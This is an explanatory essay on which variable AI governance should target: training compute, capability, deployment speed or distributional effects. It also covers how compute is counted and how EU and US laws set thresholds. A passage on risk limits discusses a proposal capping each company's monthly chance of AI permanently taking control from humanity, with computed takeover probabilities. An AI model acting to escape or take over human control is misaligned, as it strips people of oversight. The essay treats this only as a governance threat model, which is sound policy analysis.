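# Choosing what AI governance should target: capability, compute, deployment speed or distributional effects

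## What it means to target a variable

AI governance is the laws, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it now concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can write, program, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas older systems each did one thing. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Few companies make them, partly because of the cost. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

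Every rule for AI models must be written in terms of some quantity. Legislators who write drink-driving laws, for example, care about crashes, but they set the limit in terms of blood alcohol because a police officer can estimate it at the roadside before anybody crashes. Blood alcohol is the law's governed variable, the quantity in which the law is written. It is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that matters more and is harder to measure. The limit misses some people who drive badly when sober and catches a few who drive tolerably after three glasses of wine. Legislators accept both errors because police can measure blood alcohol and enforce the limit.

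AI rules involve the same trade-off, but regulators have much less experience with it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the state's governor, describes thresholds as a standard way to decide whom a regulation covers, but calls them imperfect proxies because they favour what can be measured, even when the underlying risk can't be fully measured. AI rules could target four main variables: how much computation went into training a model, what the model can do, how fast companies build and release AI, and who gains and loses from it. These variables fall at different points in the process that leads from computer chips to effects on people, and most of the disagreement about them stems from those differences in position.

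### From chips to people

The process starts with specialised chips, which developers install by the thousand in data centres. A few firms dominate the supply. According to *Governance Targets*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones and ASML makes the machines TSMC needs. "Compute" refers to both the chips and the calculations they perform.

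Training uses those chips to make a model, which is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. In the first phase, pretraining, the computer processes an enormous body of text and other data and adjusts the weights little by little so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Engineers count the work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the total is the model's training compute. Post-training then uses more targeted training to turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, reasons through problems and uses tools.

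A model's abilities emerge from training rather than being written in by hand. AI is grown more than designed, as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki put it in *An Alien Mind* (2026), and large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. This creates a timing problem for anyone drafting a rule, because a developer can estimate training compute before the run begins but can discover what the model can do (its capabilities) only by testing it. The test results also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do.

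Running a trained model is called inference. Every question a user types uses some inference compute, and a developer can increase the amount by letting the model produce a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that capability gains in 2025 came increasingly from post-training and extra inference compute, rather than from larger models alone. Two copies of one model, with identical training compute, can therefore perform quite differently if one gets more inference compute.

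The company that trains a new model is normally its first user. A developer's own use of a model, before or without public release, is called internal deployment. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote in August 2026 that AI companies appear to use their best models in-house for weeks to months before releasing them to the public. Some of that use is writing code and running experiments for the next model, so deployment also feeds back into development.

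A company can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on machines it controls and sell access over the internet, which lets it watch for misuse, tighten safeguards or withdraw the model. Or it can make an open-weight release, putting the weights online for anyone to download. Researchers and poorer organisations benefit a good deal from open weights, but nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where no one is monitoring. A rule that depends on the developer's continued control has little effect once the weights are public.

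The last variable is AI's effects on people: jobs, wages, medicine, computer security, and who holds power over whom. These effects appear late and are hard to separate from everything else that happens in an economy. Using evidence published before December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Economists looking at the same early evidence disagree about how large the effects will eventually be.

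The numbers at the start of this chain are available early and fairly easy to check, but the things people care about are at the end of it.

### The four candidates

Training compute is an input. A licensing rule that restricts new motorcyclists to small engines also targets an input, since the authorities check the engine size and don't need to know the rider's skill or plans. The best-known example in AI is the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

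Capability is what a model can do as a result of the chips and training used to build it. A rule that targets capability works like a driving test, which assesses how well the candidate drives regardless of how many lessons they took. The large developers' own safety policies take this approach. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and each of these requires stronger security and stricter deployment controls when a model reaches a described level of ability, called a capability threshold.

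People use "slowing down AI" to mean two different things. One is reducing deployment speed, which is how fast companies release trained models and how fast people and firms adopt them. The other is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable frontier models, whether or not anyone releases them. Either can happen without the other. A company could release nothing for a year while its internal models improved every month, or it could stop training altogether while rapidly expanding the use of its existing models.

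Some rules fall between targeting capability and targeting deployment speed. In November 2026 Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The rule delays one kind of internal deployment in order to pace the frontier. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the number of days absurdly small. He was objecting to the length of the delay, and someone could agree with him and still think a waiting period is the right sort of rule.

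Distributional effects are changes in how income, work, access and power are divided among people, firms and countries. Unemployment benefit is a familiar rule that targets them. It pays when someone loses a job, and officials do not have to establish which technology was responsible. Wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paying job, is one measure under discussion for workers displaced by AI.

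AI rules could target harm directly, as rules in other industries do. American aviation guidance holds that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites that figure and regards such thresholds as ideal in theory, but considers estimates of AI risk still highly unreliable. Aviation risk can be calculated from a long record of flights and failures, while a frontier model is usually too new to have a comparable record. Rules therefore have to target proxies for risk. The paper ranks capability as a better proxy than training compute, though compute is easier to measure and forecast.

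### Three jobs for a variable

Choosing a variable settles only part of a rule. Its author also has to decide what job the variable will do.

A trigger is a value at which duties begin, such as testing a model or reporting it to an authority. A developer that crosses it may continue, subject to those duties. A limit is a value that nobody may exceed. An outcome measure is a variable that officials track to learn whether a policy is working, and no duty or prohibition depends on it.

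One set of proposals can contain all of these. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an example in June 2026. In the scheme that Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, lays out, training compute is the trigger: a model above a certain amount must go to a qualified third party, which tests it for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate the other dangers. The test results then serve as a limit, because the government could block a model whose risks it judged unacceptable. Job displacement appears as an outcome measure, which Amodei wants governments to track with much better economic statistics than they have now. (The same essay also proposes wage insurance and other support, and those would turn effects on workers into a trigger for payments.)

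Compute can also serve as a limit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide up their computing power, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that no company use more than a capped share, 15% in the main estimate, for research to make models more capable. In the paper's example, a company starts out using 64%. This share is a different quantity from the compute used to train a single model, but people often use "compute limits" loosely for both.

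A rough proxy can be good enough for a trigger but unacceptable for a limit, because mistakes in setting a limit are more serious. If a legislature sets a trigger too low, some harmless models go through tests they didn't need, whereas a limit set too low prevents harmless models from being built or released.

Much of the dispute over training compute may come from people having different uses for it in mind. Critics point out that better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same computation, and that small specialised models could be dangerous while staying well under any likely threshold. *Governance Targets* accepts both objections and still recommends compute thresholds as a first screen to pick out models for a closer look. Koessler and colleagues call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, and they too want it as an initial filter, with capability as the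 key trigger for additional safety measures. A critic who says "compute does not measure danger" and a supporter who says "keep the compute threshold" may therefore agree on the facts. The critic is rejecting compute as a measure of how dangerous a model is, while the supporter wants to use it to decide which models somebody should examine. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes European law as working in roughly the supporter's way, with the compute figure bringing a model under scrutiny and capability thresholds then determining how strictly it should be treated.

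Using compute to screen models and capability tests to assess them resolves only part of the argument. A screen is useful only if it catches most of the models it should, and a model that falls below the compute threshold may never get the capability test that would have exposed it. Critics and supporters disagree about how often this happens, which is an empirical question.

### Why the choice is pressing in late 2026

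AI has begun to speed up its own development. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published that November, is more cautious. It attributes a steep improvement in the company's pretraining during 2026 mostly to long-running research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Both accounts may be right, since OpenAI's covers one company's pretraining and Amodei's covers the whole industry's progress. If AI does become good at finding better training methods, a given number of FLOP will produce more ability each year, and the threshold in a rule written in FLOP will gradually correspond to more capable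 models.

Legislators have already written compute thresholds into law, but the training compute of frontier language models is growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 17 months, enough to go from the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the 10^26 FLOP threshold in a 2023 American executive order, since revoked. A threshold that only the very largest models cross today can therefore cover many ordinary models within a couple of years.

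The companies are also publicly debating which measure a slowdown should use. OpenAI proposes common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, which falls somewhere between training compute and capability on the chain. It has not named a value for the first limit. PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that researchers at Google DeepMind and the head of AI at Microsoft have both questioned the measure, the latter because different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level come into existence, which makes capability the variable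 again. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that pacing has become popular before anyone has agreed on what it would mean in practice, and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first.

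## Naming the harm and testing the candidates

To avoid a flawed rule, a policymaker should name the harm before choosing a variable. "Making AI safe" is too vague a starting point. A terrorist might get a model's help with a biological weapon, a clinic might rely on a model that misreads its patients' records, and a publisher might stop hiring junior writers. A variable that tracks the first of these harms may not track the last at all. After naming the harm, the policymaker can decide whether the variable will serve as a trigger, a limit or an outcome measure, and should do so before comparing candidates.

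*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends much the same order, since by default it matches the threshold to the policy's purpose. Legislators who want to shelter start-ups can exempt firms with few employees or little revenue. To prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, they can sort models by how they score on tests of it. If they fear disruption from mass adoption, they can set the threshold by number of users, as the European Union does in placing extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there.

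### Six tests for a variable

Most of the tests come from three documents. The California Report has a chapter on how to decide which developers a law covers. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the view of an industry body whose members develop frontier models.

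The variable has to track the harm. A developer's headcount fails this test, although it does well on almost all the others. Regulators can learn it early and verify it, and a company can't easily fake it. But the California Report advises against using it, because small firms can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. A headcount rule would also catch huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

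Regulators also need to know the value in time to act on it. Estimates of training compute come first, then test results, and evidence of effects on the public only after deployment. This order limits what a rule can require. A law can't sensibly regulate how a developer handles its training data if the developer learns only after releasing the model that the law applies. The Frontier Model Forum says that preparing for biological and cyber threats can take a lot of time and resources, which is a reason to set thresholds before development begins.

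Outsiders should be able to check the value. This statement got the strongest agreement of all 98 in the survey, with a mean of 1.56. The California Report cites an earlier New York law on AI as a warning that a law may have little effect if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them. Candidates differ a good deal in how easily outsiders can check them. An outside tester can repeat a capability test, but checking training compute may mean monitoring the developer's computers, and the size of a training dataset may be impossible to observe from outside.

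A good variable is hard to game, which matters because the people who know most about a new model usually work for the company that wants to sell it. Schuett and colleagues found strong agreement (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set, and nearly as strong agreement (1.44) that companies may downplay risks to stay under a risk threshold.

A governance target should also spare harmless actors. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a compute threshold may leave out small models with harmful abilities while overwhelming evaluators with large models that have only benign ones. Raising the threshold would include fewer harmless models but miss more harmful ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. One respondent to a public consultation that ran alongside the survey said that a threshold set too high becomes "a decorative measure".

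Finally, regulators must be able to update the rule. Survey participants wanted thresholds to be "future-proof" (1.47), by which the researchers meant that regulators should revise them often. The California Report recommends that regulators be able to replace the metric as well as the value. The EU's AI Act partly allows this, since a scientific panel can raise an alert about a model that falls below every numerical threshold.

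No variable does well on all six tests, and how much each weakness matters depends on the job.

### The same threshold as a trigger and as a limit

An invented example shows how much it matters what a proxy is used for. Suppose developers finish 50 models a year, 4 of them dangerous, and a regulator is choosing between two thresholds for a proxy. The low threshold flags 20 models, including all 4 dangerous ones. The high threshold flags 8, including 3 dangerous ones. Testing a model costs $5 million and always reveals whether it is dangerous. A dangerous model that nobody catches does $500 million of damage, and blocking a harmless model forgoes $200 million of benefits.

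If the threshold is a trigger for testing, the low threshold costs $100 million for 20 tests and misses no dangerous models. The high threshold costs only $40 million for tests, but it misses one dangerous model, which adds $500 million and brings the total to $540 million. If the threshold is a limit, the regulator blocks every flagged model without testing it. The low limit then blocks 16 harmless models, at a cost of $3.2 billion. The high limit blocks 5 harmless models, which costs $1 billion, and the dangerous model it misses brings the total to $1.5 billion.

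| Threshold | Models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Dangerous models missed | Cost as a trigger | Cost as a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 16 | 0 | $100m | $3.2bn |
| High | 8 | 5 | 1 | $540m | $1.5bn |

The better threshold depends on whether crossing it triggers a test or blocks the model, even though the proxy is equally accurate in both cases. Lowering the threshold catches one more dangerous model either way. With a trigger, this requires 12 more tests and costs $60 million, but with a limit, it means blocking 11 more models and costs $2.2 billion. With no rule, the damage would be $2 billion, so the low limit is worse than doing nothing.

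These results assume perfect tests and depend on the size of the harm. If the tests missed one of the 4 dangerous models, the low trigger would cost $600 million instead of $100 million. If a missed model did $10 billion of damage, the high limit would cost $11 billion and the low limit would still cost $3.2 billion. Someone worried about engineered pandemics can therefore favour a strict limit that looks absurd to someone worried about fraud, even when they agree on how well the proxy works.

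### Three results from economics

Economists faced versions of these problems decades ago, when governments were trying to manage their economies using a few numbers. Three of their results are relevant to choosing which variable AI governance should target.

The first is Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. In the 1970s central banks set targets for the money supply because it had seemed to predict how the economy would behave. Goodhart recalls in *Goodharts law* (2018) that the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 were bound to weaken such relationships somewhat, but that they broke down worst for the measures central banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when people put pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as an offhand joke, but later used it seriously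 to examine the European Central Bank's strategy (Goodhart, 2006).

People usually quote Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The original is more precise because it concerns a relationship between two things, which can fail even if everyone measures both honestly. Training compute became a guide to capability when developers had no legal reason to use less of it. A threshold gives them one, and its strength depends on whether the threshold serves as a trigger or a limit. In the invented example, a developer that stays under a trigger avoids a $5 million test, but staying under a limit could save a model worth up to $200 million, so a variable that is safe enough from gaming as a trigger may not be as a limit.

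The second result comes from the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen. Economists normally take a policy as given and work out its effects. In *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, Tinbergen (1952) instead fixed the effects a government wants and solved for the policy. Suppose a single instrument *z* affects two goals, so that *y₁ = az* and *y₂ = bz*. Choosing *z* to get the right value of *y₁* forces *y₂* to equal *(b/a)y₁*, which may not be the value the government wants. Hitting both targets generally takes a second instrument that affects them in different proportions. A government with more targets than instruments therefore has an inconsistent policy. If it has more instruments than targets, many settings would work, and it has to specify its goals more exactly to choose among them.

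This requires enough independent instruments, each of which may affect every goal, so the common summary, "one instrument for each goal", is slightly misleading. For example, a government that wanted to prevent biological attacks and keep junior writers in work could not expect a cap on training compute to do both. Even if the cap were low enough to achieve the first goal, publishers might go on replacing writers with models that already existed.

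The third result concerns whether a regulator that has chosen a variable should fix its amount or put a price on it. In AI, for example, a regulator might cap or tax the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Weitzman (1974) showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* that the two approaches are equivalent under perfect information. The regulator finds the amount at which one more unit would cost as much as it is worth, and can either order that amount or set the price that leads firms to it. The approaches differ when the regulator is unsure what compliance costs. Fixing the amount leaves the cost uncertain, while fixing the price leaves the amount uncertain because firms cut back less than expected if their costs turn out high.

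For small errors, Weitzman derived the advantage of prices over quantities as

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2(C″)²

σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. C″ is how steeply marginal cost rises, and B″, a negative number, is how steeply the benefit of one more unit falls. Since everything else in the formula is positive, its sign is the sign of B″ + C″. Fixing the amount is better exactly when benefits are more sharply curved than costs. Weitzman's extreme case is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights would be efficient in the usual sense, but disastrously few planes might turn up.

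For AI, the "good" in the formula is restraint. If danger jumps at a particular point, say when a model becomes able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, the formula favours a cap. If harm builds up gradually, as when one employer after another cuts junior jobs, it favours a tax. Uncertainty about the benefits of restraint drops out of the formula, so not knowing how dangerous AI is gives no reason in itself to prefer a cap to a tax. But Weitzman found that caps gain an advantage when the costs and benefits of restraint rise together, and this exception seems likely to matter here. The company that finds restraint most expensive may be the one with the most capable and most dangerous model, and under a tax it would be the most likely to pay and carry on.

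Practical matters can override the formula. Weitzman noted that the pollution seeping from an open-pit mine is hard to measure, but that it is fairly easy to check whether the mine has adopted a particular anti-pollution technology.

### Regulating the risk itself

A rule might target risk directly instead of using a proxy, and Koessler and colleagues give the best-developed argument for trying. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. For instance, it might bar a model from raising the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Because the units are the same for every danger, regulators can be equally strict about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Companies also have to accept a figure in advance, so they can't see an estimate first and then decide it is acceptable. They remain free to find the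 cheapest way to reduce the risk.

The obstacle is estimating the risk, because frontier AI lacks aviation's long record and, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, its well-understood ways of failing. AI regulators also cannot simply copy an acceptable level of risk from another industry or country, because those levels vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

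They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and work out the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. Developers would then test for that ability, and the risk estimate would inform the decision without settling it. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed took a similar view. They strongly agreed that a model exceeding a risk threshold should get more scrutiny before release (1.49), but their mean score was 0.00 on whether the threshold should strictly determine the decision.

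Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would give risk estimates much more power. Of their several proposals for pacing AI, they think a limit on risk would be best if a government could run it well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's operations, and the government would enforce a maximum. Their example is a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month, where existential risk means roughly the chance that AI permanently takes control from humanity.

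The 1% monthly risk compounds across companies and over time. If three companies all operate at the limit and their risks are independent, the chance of getting through a month safely is 0.99³, or about 97%. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99³⁶, or 30%, over a year, and 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or 42%, over 18 months. The 18-month figure is close to 40% because Lifland and colleagues derived the monthly limit from a total of around that size. They assumed for illustration that unrestrained development would carry a 75% chance of takeover, and that 40% was about the best the United States could do alone while staying ahead of China. They call the resulting limit enormously high. Converted to an hourly rate, it is about 14,000 times aviation's one in a billion, and the event it covers would be far worse.

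A limit set per company and per month also fails to cap the total risk, which depends on how many companies are competing and how long the dangerous period lasts. One company operating at the limit for 18 months would create a 17% risk, while three would create a 42% risk. If slower development stretched the period to three years, three companies at the same limit would create a 66% risk. A regulator that cared about the total would have to tighten the monthly limit as more companies competed or the period grew longer.

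The main objection to any such limit is that the estimates are too subjective to enforce. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can exploit the uncertainty to make whatever figure they want look plausible. Lifland and colleagues largely accept that this objection applies to their own proposal. They expect companies to pressure the assessors, and they worry that a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder under a compute rule that applies equally to everyone.

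It might help to have one assessor estimate the chance that an attacker acquires a pathogen and another the chance that the attacker then releases it. This makes the overall estimate harder for one person to manipulate, but there is still no accident record to check it against. If two assessors put the same risk at 0.5% and 2%, nobody could show who was right, even though the difference would decide whether a company could keep operating.

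### Regulating models or regulating their uses

Another response to the weakness of proxies is to regulate how people use AI. In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) compare AI to cars. They describe experienced drivers taking big Ford pickups down a narrow street at 10 miles an hour, and teenagers driving little Fiats at 90. The Fiats are the greater danger, even though the pickups are more powerful. Similarly, a medical model trained mainly on records from North American hospitals may be unreliable in a rural African clinic, however little computation went into it. Bias, false answers and disinformation all occur in models far below the frontier. Frazier and Reddie add that compute thresholds could drive developers to countries with laxer rules, or hold back large, low-risk models for climate research.

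People who prefer to regulate models point out that only a few companies train frontier models, whereas millions of people use them, and that a regulator can deal with those companies before the models reach anyone. A rule about use often arrives too late for the worst harms. Someone planning a biological attack is already breaking the law, and punishing them afterwards does not undo the harm. Some dangers could also arise while a developer is using a new model internally, with no outside user involved. The California Report observes that developers may know little about how their models are used downstream, particularly once they have released the weights.

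Supporters of use-based rules can reply that watching a few companies doesn't help if the harm comes from someone else's small model, and that restricting a general-purpose model blocks its good uses along with its bad ones. Koessler and colleagues take seriously the related objection that developers of a general-purpose technology, like suppliers of electricity, can't foresee everything people will do with it and shouldn't be responsible for all of it.

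The car comparison supports both sides, since road law also regulates vehicles. Manufacturers have to meet safety standards before they sell a car, and driving a heavy lorry usually requires a special licence. Frazier and Reddie are less opposed to regulating models than their title suggests. They accept compute as a trigger for closer scrutiny. Their main proposal is that AI labs disclose information about training data so that others can rate a model's suitability for particular uses, which would put more of the burden on developers than on users.

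There is still dispute over which harms belong to which kind of rule. Koessler and colleagues offer a workable criterion: the case for making the developer responsible is stronger when a single event could cause large-scale harm and nobody further down the chain could be held to account. A biological attack meets that criterion. The clinic with the unreliable model mostly doesn't, because medical regulators can identify the clinic and its supplier and correct errors as they appear. The publisher that stops hiring junior writers is harder to place, because it has broken no rule about use, the model has worked as intended, and the harm comes from thousands of employers making similar decisions.

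## Counting training compute and setting a threshold

Legislators who want to regulate frontier developers have to define which companies that includes, and so far they have mostly used a training compute threshold. To apply the threshold, someone has to estimate how many operations it took to train a particular model, starting from either the model's design or the hardware that trained it.

### Two ways to count

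Start with the design. A model's parameters are essentially its weights, and developers split the training text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. To predict the next token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more. So, roughly,

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

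A hypothetical Model M uses 400 billion parameters on each token and trains on 60 trillion tokens. Training it requires 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) = 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP.

The hardware estimate needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Suppose Model M's developer ran 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation for 1,000 hours, or 3.6 million seconds. That also comes to 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP.

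Heim and Koessler give the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second and therefore 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. The example is simplified, as they acknowledge, and assumes full utilisation. At 40% utilisation the chip would do about 7.5 × 10^19, so leaving out utilisation, which is an easy mistake, would overstate the total by a factor of 2.5.

Heim and Koessler don't think the details of the method matter much, because the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 30% error equals a little over two months of growth. This is reassuring for a regulator who wants to know roughly which models are at the frontier, but less so for a company whose estimate is 9 × 10^25 when the law's threshold is 10^26.

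### What goes into the total

The choice of which operations to count can change the training compute total by more than 30%. In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) found no standardised method that works across different model designs and kinds of training. They propose counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters, while allowing specific exclusions. (The study shares its main title, *Training Compute Thresholds*, and one author, Lennart Heim, with Heim and Koessler's paper.)

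Mixture-of-experts models are a common source of error because each token passes through only a few of their many sub-networks. The formula should include only the parameters used for each token, called active parameters, and outsiders often don't know how many there are. If Model M had 2 trillion parameters in total but used 400 billion per token, putting the total into the formula would give 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP, five times too much.

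Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to count. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training then makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, because the parameters aren't being updated yet. Suppose Model M writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts and its developer trains it on the best 2 trillion. Generating the attempts takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP and training on the selected ones takes 4.8 × 10^24, so most of the compute is used for inference, even though it happens during training. American legislation counts computing for "reinforcement learning" but doesn't specify whether that includes generating the attempts the developer discarded.

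Synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, raises a similar problem. A recital of the EU's AI Act, an explanatory passage before the law's articles, includes synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute. The laws in California and New York and the main bill in Congress list the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other modifications, but not synthetic data. A developer that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to generate training text would have to count that compute in Europe but could argue for excluding it in America.

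Discarded runs are simpler to handle under the rule that Erben and colleagues propose. If a company abandons a training run and starts again, the abandoned run doesn't count, because it never updated the parameters of the model the company eventually deployed. The total can therefore be far below the compute the company used to develop the model.

Other companies may then fine-tune the model, or train it further for their own purposes. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat such a company as the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than about a third of the compute that trained the original. For Model M, that would be 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly five times the European threshold for a whole model, so hardly any company that adapts it would count as a provider of a new model. California and New York also seem to exclude a firm that lightly fine-tunes somebody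 else's model, because they define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross their threshold.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining compute. They argued that the research linking compute to performance concerned pretraining, and that re-measuring a model every time someone fine-tuned it would be impractical. Fine-tuning also used little compute, usually around 1% of the pretraining amount and 14% in the largest case they knew of. This last argument soon weakened. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, used about 20% of its compute budget on post-training, according to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite. If Model M's budget were split the same way, its total would rise from 1.44 × 10^26 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues include post-training, but say their advice would probably have been different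 a year earlier.

They also warn that every definition gives developers a reason to design models that comply with its wording but not its purpose. If a law counted only pretraining compute, for instance, companies near the threshold would have a reason to move work into later stages.

### The case for using compute anyway

Despite these difficulties, Heim and Koessler consider training compute the most suitable measure for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a regulator's attention. They base their argument on scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls predictably as pretraining compute increases. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models are more useful to criminals, and their failures do more damage because more people depend on them.

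This argument weakens as it moves from loss to specific abilities. Compute is strongly related to loss. In an Epoch AI chart of 231 language models that Erben and colleagues reproduce, larger runs clearly reached lower loss. But Erben and colleagues describe the correlation between compute and average performance across many tasks as weak, and they don't consider compute a reliable predictor of performance on any single task. Helping someone make a pathogen is closer to a single task than to an average, so compute is least useful for predicting the kind of ability that worries regulators most.

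The practical advantages are easier to defend. Regulators can have the compute figure early. Evading the threshold is also unattractive, because a company that trains with less compute will generally get a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but Heim and Koessler see this as gradual progress across the field that a regulator can follow, not as evasion.

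Compute also costs money, so a threshold exempts small developers without regulators having to define them. Training Model M takes 100 million chip-hours. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, that costs $200 million, far more than a university department or a typical start-up could pay.

Effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in algorithms, would be a better guide to danger, but Heim and Koessler reject it as a first screen because, like capability, it is much harder to measure. The number of users is also unsuitable because nobody knows it before release. Showing that compute predicts danger poorly therefore doesn't identify another measure that regulators could have before training starts. Heim and Koessler would let regulators attach precautionary safety measures to a compute threshold, but only if a company could drop them once closer examination showed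 they were unnecessary.

### What the thresholds do in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold by designating it. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and don't depend on the company's revenue.

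The first American threshold was ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they were protecting the weights and what their safety tests had found. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California then adopted the same figure in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, listed as *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must publish a short report with each new model, covering, for example, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.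 Those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers". They must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 while complaining that it lacked "adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that made it nearly a copy of California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the date they take effect. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test, but allows only 72 hours for reporting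 an incident. It also forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. That makes the threshold a little like the start of a licensing scheme, although a company doesn't have to show that its model is safe.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would set a national threshold of 10^26 operations and sort developers into three tiers. All frontier developers would have to publish a report with each new model and report safety incidents. Those that, over the past 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development would also have to publish a risk plan and pay for a yearly independent audit. Companies with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion would need continuing assessment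 by a government-licensed verifier.

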